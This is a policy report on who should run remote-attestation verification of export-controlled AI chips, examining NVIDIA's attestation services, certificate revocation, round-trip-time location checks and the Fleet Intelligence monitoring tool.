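# Who should run the services that verify governed AI chips

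## What an attestation verifier does

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere what it is and what software it runs. The machine produces a signed report, and a separate party, the verifier, checks the report and issues a verdict. Cloud customers use this to decide whether a rented machine may handle confidential data. Since the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, policy researchers have also proposed using it to check, months or years after a sale, that a chip in a foreign data centre is the one the exporter shipped and is still where the buyer promised to keep it. Whoever does that checking gains some power over other people's hardware, so the choice of verifier is political as well as technical.

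### Why anyone checks a chip after sale

An AI chip is *governed* when its sale, location or use falls under rules that someone checks. Today those rules are mostly US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. An export licence specifies where a chip may go at the time of export but does not keep it there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled to China through 2025 (the H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip used as a common unit). The range is wide because most of the trade is hidden, but the median, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. In September 2026, the research group C4ADS (2026) found that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through university purchases and transshipment via Southeast Asia.

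Export rules have also begun to apply after chips are delivered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. It also covers data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, so a chip that was lawful on arrival can become unlawful without being moved. Attestation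 helps only partly, because a chip's signed report does not show who is renting it.

Export controls assume that somebody can verify all this after the sale, but Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls do not supply the means. Traditionally, an inspector checks serial numbers against a list. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how that can go wrong in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. A 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and setting up non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to count. A secret key inside a working chip is much harder to copy than a sticker, and a dummy server has no such key.

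Avellar and Grunewald think BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could do the checking, although no accreditation scheme exists yet. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location verification on controlled chips. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use NVIDIA's monitoring tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

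### One check, step by step

Suppose BIS wants to know whether a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia is genuine and runs approved firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced a given signature.

The verifier begins by sending a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts the nonce in a report with measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and signs the report. Without the nonce, a cheater could record one good report and replay it for years. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that the nonce proves that the chip signed after the verifier asked, but the measurements may date from the last time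 the chip started up. Their document, usually known as RFC 9334, is the reference model for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It is an informational text, so nobody is required to follow it, but engineers widely use its vocabulary.

The verifier now checks where the key came from. The report comes with a device certificate, the chipmaker's signed statement that this key belongs to a genuine chip. Another certificate authenticates the key that signed the device certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that the verifier already holds. The verifier checks whether any certificate in this chain has been revoked. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the published measurements that approved firmware and drivers should produce. Finally, it signs a verdict. In the format described in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the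 verdict contains the nonce, an overall pass or fail, and the status of the certificates, with a reason for any revocation.

A verdict has no effect until a relying party acts on it. The relying party might be a cloud customer who withholds data from a machine that fails verification, or a BIS official who opens an investigation. Each relying party applies its own rules, so two of them may respond differently to the same verdict.

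The verdict can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the data centre sends its report to the verifier, keeps the signed verdict and shows it to whoever asks. In their background-check model, the relying party receives the raw report and forwards it to the verifier. The data centre can show the same passport to many relying parties for as long as they accept it as fresh, whereas a background check needs the verifier to be available each time.

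### Five jobs that different bodies can hold

Birkholz and colleagues define roles but do not specify who fills them. An organisation can hold several roles or share one with others. For a governed chip, the work consists of five jobs.

| Job | Role in RFC 9334 | What the holder controls |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying keys | Endorser | Which chips count as genuine |
| Publishing reference values | Reference Value Provider | Which firmware and drivers count as approved |
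| Keeping the revocation list | None | Which certificates have lost their standing |
| Judging reports | Verifier, under a policy set by the Verifier Owner | Whether a given report passes |
| Acting on verdicts | Relying Party, under a policy set by the Relying Party Owner | What happens to the chip's operator |

One cell in the table is empty because RFC 9334 requires verifiers and relying parties to check for revocation when they validate a certificate chain, but leaves the question of who maintains the revocation list to other standards. One of those standards is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the internet's usual way of checking whether a certificate is still good. Its specification, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), lets any of three parties sign the answer: the authority that issued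 the certificate, a responder that authority has appointed, or a responder whose key the requester has chosen to trust. A government or treaty body could therefore keep a revocation list for chips it did not make, provided that verifiers agreed to trust its key.

So "who runs the verifier?" is five questions, and the answer to one can mislead about the others. Suppose BIS builds its own verifier and runs it on its own premises with its own staff, while the chipmaker keeps the first three jobs in the table. If the chipmaker releases a new driver and is slow to publish the reference values, every chip that installs the driver will fail the government's check. If the chipmaker revokes a certificate, BIS's verifier will report a failure that BIS never decided on. Alternatively, the chipmaker could do all the technical work while a regulator decides only what a failed check leads to. NVIDIA already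 divides its attestation suite into separate services for judging reports, for reference values and for certificate status, though it runs all three.

### Timing a reply to bound a chip's location

A genuine chip with approved firmware can still be in the wrong country. Satellite positioning is a poor remedy, because its signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, equipment costing about $200 can fake them. IAPS favours timing the chip's reply. A landmark server, meaning a server at a known place, sends the nonce and starts a clock; the chip signs and answers; the server stops the clock. Since the signal has travelled there and back,

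d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance to the chip, v the speed of the signal and t the round-trip time. Light moves through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is nearly always shorter, because the chip needs time to sign and cables seldom run straight.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 ms, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, or 1,500 km if the signal went by radio at close to 300,000 km per second. Either limit rules out mainland China, which begins more than 2,000 km away. The verifier cannot tell from this reply whether the chip is in Malaysia or Indonesia, because parts of both lie inside the circle. To tell them apart, it needs several servers and looks at where their circles overlap. A reply after 30 ms would prove very little,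 because a 3,000 km radius also includes southern China.

This asymmetry makes the method hard to cheat. An operator can delay the chip's answer, but that only widens the circle of possible locations, and, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains, a chip that could be almost anywhere on Earth is a reason to investigate. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip can seem nearer than it is only if something else answers in its place. This is the real danger. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract the chip's key, after which another device near the landmark server could sign on behalf of a chip in another country. They propose recognising each chip by the quirks of its hardware, a method that re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only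 in small-scale tests.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a trial in which round-trip times excluded nine of eleven decoy data-centre locations around the world and accepted the true site. One of the 169 probes that responded gave a physically impossible result because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The method draws circles around landmark servers, so its accuracy depends on their registered addresses. Whoever runs and registers those servers therefore does part of the verification.

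IAPS estimates that a software-only version would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It would miss chips in transit or in a warehouse because they have no network connection. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommend adding a small number of physical inspections.

### What revocation does by itself

Revoking a certificate withdraws it, so that later checks on the device or its firmware fail. Santesson and colleagues allow three answers to a query about a certificate: good, revoked and unknown. At a minimum, "good" means only that no certificate with that serial number and still within its validity period is revoked. It does not necessarily mean that such a certificate was ever issued. "Revoked" means the asker should reject the certificate, whether the revocation is permanent or a temporary hold. If the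 answer is "unknown", the asker may try another source.

None of the three answers changes how the chip runs, so a chip with a revoked certificate computes as fast as before. IAPS compares attestation to the blocklists of stolen phones that mobile networks keep. The network looks up a handset's identity number and refuses the connection if the number is listed. A blocked phone still switches on, but without the network it loses most of its use. A smuggled AI chip loses much less, because smugglers who run their own cluster don't need a verdict from anyone. Revocation affects them only if they need something that requires a verdict, such as a firmware update, or have a customer who checks.

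Stopping the chip requires another mechanism, a relying party inside the machine that acts on the verifier's verdicts. Birkholz and colleagues give a modest example, a timer in a protected part of a computer that forces a restart unless it keeps receiving fresh, favourable verdicts. Chips that slow down or halt without a renewed licence would apply the same idea more severely, and Ansari classes them as still needing research and development.

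### Four questions for any arrangement

One way to test how much the system depends on one vendor is to suppose that the chipmaker goes out of business or stops cooperating, and see which checks still work. The verifier obviously depends on the chipmaker's certificates, but it can partly avoid this by storing the public keys of particular chips, after an initial check with the maker or a security analysis of the device, and then trusting those keys directly. It may also depend on the vendor's software to read the reports, which is less obvious. Each vendor has its own report format, and *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifiers commonly load vendors' libraries to parse it, so a bug or backdoor in one library can compromise the verifier for every make of chip.

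To trust a verifier, a foreign government has to believe that the verdicts are honest and that the reports do not give away too much, since an attacker could use a report showing outdated firmware to pick a target. It also has reason to doubt the reports if the factory generates a chip's private key outside the chip and copies it in, because anyone who kept the original could forge reports from that chip. A verifier can attest its own software to its users, but they then have to trust whoever made the verifier's hardware.

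A relying party that cannot reach the verifier must either refuse the chip (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Failing closed makes an outage look like a violation, so whoever runs the verifier could create an apparent violation by taking it offline. Failing open lets a cheater avoid the check by cutting the connection. Stored verdicts reduce the problem, but they can be out of date. If a verdict is valid for 24 hours, an outage shorter than the time remaining does no harm, but a chip whose certificate is revoked just after the check will keep passing for a day.

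Who can revoke certificates, and on whose orders, matters more when a revocation affects more chips. Revoking a device certificate affects one chip, but revoking the certificate used to sign a set of reference values affects every chip that runs the corresponding firmware. If an issuing authority's own key leaks, OCSP permits the responder to report every certificate the authority issued as revoked, which for a chipmaker could affect all of its chips in use.

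## NVIDIA's own attestation service

NVIDIA does up to four of the five jobs for its own chips. It certifies keys, publishes reference values, keeps the revocation list and, for customers who choose the hosted option, judges the reports. Customers always do the fifth job, deciding what to do about a verdict.

NVIDIA runs three cloud services for attestation. The Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) issues verdicts, the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies reference values, and an OCSP service answers queries about certificates. NVIDIA launched NRAS on 29 July 2023, at first only for the H100, according to its *Releases*. It designed the services for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a machine and wants to be sure its owner cannot access the data. The owner has a strong incentive to help the chip pass, because a failure would lose the customer, but an export inspector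 cannot count on the owner's help.

### One check through three services

Suppose a company rents an H100 and wants to load a secret model onto it. Software on the rented machine generates a 32-byte nonce and passes it through the driver to the GPU, which returns a signed report and a chain of five certificates. The software sends all of this to NRAS, which checks the nonce, the signature and the certificates, and queries the OCSP service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

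The report also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. For each, NRAS fetches a file of reference values from the RIM service. NVIDIA signs both files and can revoke the signing certificates, so NRAS checks those certificates through OCSP too. It then compares the reference values with the measurements and signs a verdict.

According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the RIM service, the reference values cover the hardware's fixed configuration, its firmware, its state during start-up and operation, the microcode that the driver loads, and some proprietary data structures. NVIDIA generates the values while it builds each driver and VBIOS. An outside body therefore cannot publish them first, and could check them independently only by repeating the build, which would require NVIDIA's source code.

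NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS explains that the service runs inside an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that can attest its own software. This should reassure a foreign government that worries about tampering, but it brings in a second American company, Amazon. The error codes in NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* include a failure to fetch a "Nitro" attestation document, and Nitro is Amazon's enclave technology. In April 2025, an IETF working group recorded a reply from the RIM service that also contained Amazon identifiers. A government that does not want to take NVIDIA's word would have to rely on Amazon's, and both companies are subject to US law.

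### A verdict, field by field

A verdict consists of one signed token for the whole request and one for each GPU. The overall token contains a cryptographic fingerprint of every GPU's token, so nobody can swap in a token from another request. Intel (2026), whose attestation service can pass GPU reports to NVIDIA, publishes a sample verdict on two Blackwell GPUs. These are the main fields for the first GPU.

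| Field | Sample value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | NRAS | Who signed the verdict |
| Nonce | 64 hexadecimal digits | Ties the verdict to one request |
| Hardware model | GB100 | The type of chip |
| Device identity | A 48-digit number | Which individual chip |
| Secure boot | True | The chip's secure boot is switched on |
| Debugging | Disabled | The chip's debugging functions are closed |
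| Report signature | Verified | The chip's key signed the report |
| Device certificate | "Good", expires 31 December 9999 | The key belongs to a genuine chip and NVIDIA has not revoked it |
| Driver certificate | "Good", expires 8 December 2027 | The driver's reference values are authentic |
| VBIOS certificate | "Good", expires 17 October 2027 | The firmware's reference values are authentic |
| Measurements | "Success" | The report matches the reference values |
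| Warning | Empty | No certificate is on temporary hold |

An expiry year of 9999 conventionally means that a certificate has no expiry date. NVIDIA can therefore withdraw a chip only by revoking a certificate, whereas if device certificates lasted a year, it could do so by declining to renew the chip's certificate. The lack of an expiry date also protects the owner, because the chip's identity does not depend on NVIDIA remembering or agreeing to renew its certificate.

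The certificates on the reference values expire, so an owner who changes nothing will eventually fail a strict check unless NVIDIA signs the values again with a newer certificate. For the firmware in Intel's sample, this will happen from 17 October 2027. The common part of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises updating to a version with valid certificates.

The token has no field for the chip's location, its owner or its export licence. A smuggled H100 in mainland China would get the same verdict as one in Virginia if it ran approved firmware and NVIDIA had not revoked its certificate. An inspector would also have to make operators switch on confidential computing mode first, because NVIDIA describes its verification tools as checking GPUs that run in that mode.

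Older tokens contain less detail about why a chip failed attestation. In version 2.0 of the format, which NVIDIA still documents, a single true-or-false value covers whether the device's certificate chain is sound, leads to NVIDIA, has not expired and is not revoked. An inspector who saw "false" could not tell a forged certificate from one that NVIDIA had revoked. Version 3.0, which NVIDIA introduced in April 2025, separates these checks and adds a reason for any revocation.

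### Three ways to run the check

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the hosted route in its title. In the second route, which NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes, software on the customer's machine collects and checks the report but still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA over the internet. The third is Trust Outpost, a version that customers run on their own premises and that stores copies of the reference values and certificate status responses. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems, which have no outside connection, and for organisations with strict rules on where their data may go.

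| Job | Hosted (NRAS) | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying keys | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Publishing reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, fetched online | NVIDIA, with copies on site |
| Keeping the revocation list | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, queried online | NVIDIA, with copies on site |
| Judging reports | NVIDIA | Customer, with NVIDIA's software | Customer, with NVIDIA's software |
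| Acting on verdicts | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Only one job, judging reports, changes hands.

Whether the hosted service deserves the label "most secure" depends on who might cheat. A tenant who distrusts the cloud company has good reason to want verification done outside that company's control. For export control, the party who might cheat is the data centre operator. A local verifier on the operator's own machine proves nothing to BIS, since the operator could alter the software to report a pass. BIS would have to collect the raw report and run the verifier itself.

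The local verifier lets users set the addresses of the RIM and OCSP services, so a government could point it to its own server. That server could only distribute NVIDIA's statements, because the verifier accepts only certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root. To add its own judgment about which firmware is acceptable, the government would have to change the verifier's code or apply its own rules to the verifier's result. According to NVIDIA (2026), the security chips in its networking equipment also support only attestation certificates issued by NVIDIA.

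Trust Outpost gives a customer the most independence. According to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, subscribers can download a bundle of source code along with the software, so they can inspect how it does the verifying, which might appeal to a foreign government. But a state that wanted Trust Outpost as protection against NVIDIA would still depend on NVIDIA. It would need an agreement with the company, an attestation subscription and a service key that identifies the installation to NVIDIA's cloud. The copies on site also have to come from NVIDIA and go out of date, so somebody would have to carry fresh ones into a truly isolated network.

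### How NVIDIA withdraws a chip

NVIDIA's OCSP service returns one of the standard's three answers: good, revoked or unknown. If it returns "unknown" for an NVIDIA chip, there is no other source to check. The software's default policy, defined in NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, accepts only "good", so a chip fails if NVIDIA has revoked it or if NVIDIA's server has no record of it.

The check also fails if NVIDIA has revoked a certificate higher in the GPU's chain, and those certificates are used to authenticate many chips. The OCSP service has covered the certificates on driver and VBIOS reference values since launch, according to its *Releases* page.

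NVIDIA labels the reference values of pre-release drivers with the protocol's temporary state, the certificate hold. Until December 2024, a GPU running such a driver passed, with a warning in the token. NVIDIA then changed the hosted service so that the GPU fails unless the client's request explicitly allows held certificates.

This was a sensible change, and affected customers could opt out with one line of code. It also shows how much policy the verifier decides. The chips, drivers and certificates stayed the same, but a pass became a fail because NVIDIA changed the rule on its own server. A customer with its own verifier would have kept the old rule until it chose to update. Nothing in the protocol would stop NVIDIA from also placing a hold on a device certificate, for example while it investigated a suspected diversion, although it documents the hold only as a label for software.

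When NVIDIA revokes a device or piece of software, it recommends that the user stop using it and obtain a replacement. A user with a revoked driver or VBIOS must switch to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked. Replacing a driver is inconvenient, but replacing a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars.

NVIDIA's attestation manuals and its terms for free users do not specify when the company may revoke a device certificate, how much notice it gives or how an owner can contest the decision. A certificate authority normally lists its grounds for revocation in a certificate policy. NVIDIA's Device Identity Services, which issues the certificates, has a section for certificate policies and another for reporting issues, but the attestation guides direct users with unsolved problems to a support address and a public bug tracker, which are meant for technical faults. An owner who believes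 that NVIDIA has revoked a sound chip's certificate by mistake, or under political pressure, needs someone with the authority to reverse the decision.

The revocation reason in the verdict would help only a little. The internet standard for certificates has codes for cases such as a compromised key or a withdrawn privilege, but none for a breach of export rules. If the US government ordered NVIDIA to revoke a smuggled chip's certificate, the foreign owner would probably see "privilege withdrawn" or no reason.

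### When the services do not answer

A hosted verdict needs all three services at once. If NRAS cannot reach OCSP or download a reference file, it returns an error code and an empty verdict. For illustration, suppose each service is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently. All three would then be up 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time, leaving about 26 hours a year without verdicts, compared with about 9 hours if only one service were needed.

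If a network error persists, NVIDIA's verifier aborts and returns an error code. The relying party must then choose whether to fail closed, by refusing to proceed, or fail open, by proceeding without verification. A bank can postpone loading its data, but an export regulator has no similarly easy option.

NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need an API key, a code that identifies the customer, for all three services, and that it would limit the rate of requests without one. It promised commercial licences and free access for research. Ten days before the deadline, it changed the format in which clients send their keys, which broke older software. Keyless requests apparently still worked in June 2026, when Intel warned that NVIDIA might slow them down and that the service's availability for them was not guaranteed.

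The free tier is a poor basis for law enforcement. NVIDIA (2025) offers it "AS-IS", without enterprise support and outside the service-level agreement that commits the company to a given standard of availability. Customers may use it only internally, for testing, development and research. They also may not use its output to develop or provide competing products, or help anyone else do so, without NVIDIA's written approval. An independent company that verified governed chips commercially would be doing production work, and possibly competing with NVIDIA, so it would need a contract with the firm whose chips it was checking.

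Few outages of NVIDIA's attestation services are on record. NVIDIA's status page lists the three services separately. Pingoru's *Is NVIDIA NGC down?*, a third-party tracker of that page, counts 15 incidents over 12 months across NVIDIA's GPU Cloud, the platform on which customers create their API keys. These incidents typically lasted 12 hours, and the longest, in September 2026, lasted six days. None of the five components the tracker lists as most affected is an attestation service. This is mildly reassuring, though status pages include only what the company reports, and the tracker's list may leave out minor faults.

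Stored certificate answers would cover the typical outage. The sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the OCSP service is valid for one day, so a copy refreshed every *r* hours would have at least 24 − *r* hours left when an outage begins. Hourly refreshing would give at least 23 hours, enough for a 12-hour outage but not a six-day one. However, the verifier by default requires each OCSP answer to contain a fresh nonce, which a stored answer cannot have, so the customer would have to switch that check off. Someone who controls the network could then replay an old "good" answer for as long as it remains valid.

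On an air-gapped machine, the local verifier times out because it still needs to reach the OCSP service. In *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a feature request on NVIDIA's public code repository, one user complained that each start of a workload needed a live call to NRAS, and that NVIDIA documented no recommended way to store verification data and no interval for refreshing it. The request also raised the question of who should control the stored copies. A dishonest keeper, which for governed chips might be the data centre, could hold back news of a revocation.

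In practice, the system depends on NVIDIA from day to day. If NVIDIA shut the services down for good, certificates without an expiry date could still identify the chips for decades. But a verifier on default settings would stop at once because it could no longer get a fresh OCSP answer, and one that relied on stored answers would stop within a day. A government that had saved NVIDIA's reference files and wrote a verifier that skipped revocation checks could keep checking the machine in Intel's sample until 17 October 2027. To continue after that, it would have to accept expired certificates.

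### A repair that looked like tampering

A chip can also fail for reasons unrelated to its owner. Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, use a fast type of memory called HBM3. When part of that memory failed, customers used to return the whole GPU. To avoid needless returns, NVIDIA introduced a repair for certain Hopper GPUs that permanently switches off the faulty memory channel by programming fuses inside the chip. The GPU then works normally.

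But the repair changes the hardware measurements that the GPU reports. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation fails with a measurement mismatch error. The advisory lists five affected driver versions. NVIDIA recommends upgrading the driver, and suggests that customers who cannot upgrade yet show the advisory to their security teams as evidence that nobody has attacked the chip.

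A repaired GPU and a tampered one would produce the same kind of error. If a mismatch persists in normal operation with supported software, NVIDIA's general advice is to stop using the system and replace it. An owner who followed that advice here would have discarded a working GPU that NVIDIA's own procedure had just repaired. A regulator that treated each failed check as a suspected violation would have investigated honest operators who were only running an old driver.

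The episode supports both sides of the argument about who should verify. NVIDIA knew about the fuses and could explain the failures, which an outside verifier probably could not have done from mismatched fingerprints alone. But the regulator would have had no evidence of its own that the explanation was true. A dishonest operator could also cite the advisory to excuse a real modification. To rule that out, the regulator would need NVIDIA to confirm that it had repaired that particular GPU.

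### What NVIDIA learns from each check

The privacy notices for NRAS and the RIM service are identical. NVIDIA collects the user's IP address and information about the GPU, including its unique identity and the certificates that identify it. It uses the data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It sets no fixed retention period, and deletes the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes.

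The free tier's terms list the device's "unique identity key pair" among the data that NVIDIA collects. A key pair includes the private key, but a verifier needs only the public key, so this is probably loose drafting. A foreign security agency that reads the terms closely will still want the wording corrected.

Even customers who run the verifier locally for privacy send NVIDIA information about their chips. A request for reference values identifies only a driver or firmware version, which many chips share. But an OCSP query contains the certificate's serial number, so when the query is about a device certificate, NVIDIA can see which chip somebody is checking, from which internet address and when. Over time, the queries could show roughly where a chip is and how often its owner attests it. The relying party sees none of this, because the token contains no address. For now, then, NVIDIA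 is better placed than BIS to notice a chip in the wrong country, even without its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool.

A verifier can check revocation without revealing this if the issuer publishes a complete list of revoked certificates, which the verifier downloads and searches on its own premises. NVIDIA already has the means to publish one, since the certificate behind the reference values for its ConnectX-7 network card includes an address for such a list next to the address for OCSP queries.

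### The maker as judge

The best argument for leaving verification to NVIDIA is that an outsider could take over only part of it, and would still have to rely on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. If NVIDIA wanted to deceive verifiers, it could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, and they would all accept it. Moving the judging to a government or an auditor would not reduce that risk, and would add another organisation that can make mistakes or leak data.

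Outsiders also know little about the measurements they would be judging. One developer working through the attestation process for Hopper GPUs asked on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* An outside verifier can compare two fingerprints without knowing the answer, but it cannot tell whether a mismatch is harmless. NVIDIA can, and it can correct the drivers and reference values when the fault is its own. NVIDIA also has the scale to run a hosted service, so customers don't have to build anything. The service added support for the Blackwell generation in January 2025 without any work on their part.

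However, when different parties do the four jobs, they can check one another. An auditor that collects and keeps raw reports can go back years later, after a flaw in a firmware version is discovered, and find every chip that was running it. It can also compare the answers NVIDIA gives to different askers about the same certificate. Customers of a hosted service who keep only the token have NVIDIA's conclusion and little of the evidence behind it. NVIDIA could still lie to an independent auditor, but only in signed statements that the auditor could store and show to others.

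NVIDIA's commercial interests could bias its verdicts in either direction. The operators it would be judging are its customers, or its customers' customers, so a strict verdict could cost it sales. But its standard remedy for a revoked GPU is a replacement, which the owner would most likely buy from NVIDIA. Neither incentive proves bad faith, but a regulator would not normally let a company inspect its own market on those terms without outside supervision. A foreign government has a further reason for doubt, since the US government could order a change to the revocation list without the GPU's owner ever seeing the order.

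The argument that only the maker can verify is therefore convincing for certifying keys and publishing reference values, but weak for judging reports, which customers can already do with the local verifier. It is weakest for revocation. NVIDIA needs to be able to revoke a chip whose key has leaked, but deciding whether a chip violates an export rule requires evidence about where it went and who used it, and an authority whose decisions the owner can challenge, not knowledge of how the chip works.

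## NVIDIA as checker of its customers' locations

An export regulator needs evidence about where a chip went, and NVIDIA's attestation verdicts contain none. Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, might supply some. NVIDIA designed it for companies that want to monitor their own GPUs, but some of them will now have to run it so that US export inspectors can monitor those companies.

### From optional dashboard to requirement

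NVIDIA first offered the tool to early users as GPU Health. The company promised that the tool would keep data centres running by spotting overheating chips, failing memory and inconsistent drivers, and did not mention checking locations. In December 2025 NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). NVIDIA said at the time that customers choose whether to use the service, install it themselves and manage the data. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that NVIDIA made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

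On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning companies outside the US whose main business is renting out GPUs. The company said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also continue to check customers' sites after shipment. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg saw it as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

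*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence covers perhaps a quarter as many chips, and until now they have belonged to customers who volunteered, presumably those least likely to smuggle.

The requirement also leaves out many buyers. C4ADS found restricted chips reaching China through university purchases, which the requirement would not cover because universities are not neoclouds. NVIDIA has not defined "neocloud" or said whether the requirement applies to GPUs a company already owns.

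### What the software collects

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the agent reads the GPU's condition through the driver and the rest of its data from the operating system, and can export the results. By default it sends health data every minute, runs an inventory every hour and attests the GPU every 24 hours.

For the daily attestation, the agent sends the GPU's signed report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA describes a hardware signature only for this part of the process.

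| What NVIDIA receives | Where it comes from | Does the GPU sign it? | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware measurements and the key that identifies the chip | The GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | Withhold them |
| Temperature, power and utilisation | The agent, through the driver | No | Withhold or alter them |
| Machine details, such as the operating system and network interfaces | The server | No | Withhold or alter them |
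| Place label | The operator | No | Leave it blank or enter any place |
| Time delay to NVIDIA's servers | Network traffic | Not disclosed | Lengthen it, and perhaps relay it |

Attestation does not work on the older Hopper generation, although Fleet Intelligence monitors those chips too. In December 2025 an NVIDIA official said the company was looking at options for older generations, but the general release still did not support attestation for them. The record for a Hopper chip therefore consists entirely of reports from software that runs on the customer's machine and that the customer can change. The software's source code is public, so customers and governments can see exactly what it collects, but this also makes it easier to build a doctored version.

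Like attestation alone, Fleet Intelligence does not show who is renting the GPU. At the December hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott raised reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip used this way would pass every check in the table.

### A label and a stopwatch

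Location enters Fleet Intelligence in at least one way that NVIDIA documents and one that it has only described to reporters. The documented way is a label that the customer assigns. In NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer sorts it into a "compute zone", such as a data centre, a state or a country. NVIDIA's *Usage* manual for the agent shows that an operator can also set the zone from the server, overwrite it later or clear it. An operator could therefore label servers in Shenzhen as being in Kuala Lumpur.

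The other way is to measure the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's own servers. The NVIDIA official told Reuters that the software would use this delay to estimate a chip's location about as accurately as other internet services can. The user guide and the agent's manuals do not mention this feature. NVIDIA has not said whether the released product includes it, where the servers are, or whether the GPU must sign the reply that the server times.

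A distant server would be almost useless for checking a chip's location. If the nearest server were in California, about 14,000 km from Malaysia, the fastest possible reply from Malaysia through fibre would take 2 × 14,000 / 200,000 = 0.14 seconds. That would show only that the chip was within 14,000 km of California, an area that includes all of China. A server in Singapore could narrow down the location much further. NVIDIA could rent servers near its customers at little cost.

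Whether the GPU signs the timed reply is harder to fix afterwards. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration* manual, the operator can route the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that many companies use for ordinary security reasons. If the GPU is in Shenzhen and the proxy in Kuala Lumpur, NVIDIA sees a Malaysian internet address. A server that times only the opening of the connection may be timing the proxy, and the chip will seem to be in Malaysia. If the server instead waits for a fresh signature from the GPU, the message must travel about 2,500 km further each way, which adds at least 25 milliseconds.

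The time the GPU takes to sign also widens the circle in which it could be located, so either the GPU must sign quickly or the server must be able to subtract the signing time safely. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether NVIDIA has built a location check or something closer to the guess a website makes when it chooses a visitor's language.

### What an operator could leave out

According to the configuration manual, the operator can switch attestation, the inventory and machine information on or off separately. One command removes a server from the service, and the server then sends nothing until someone enrols it again. The agent also has a mode in which it writes its data to local files instead of sending it.

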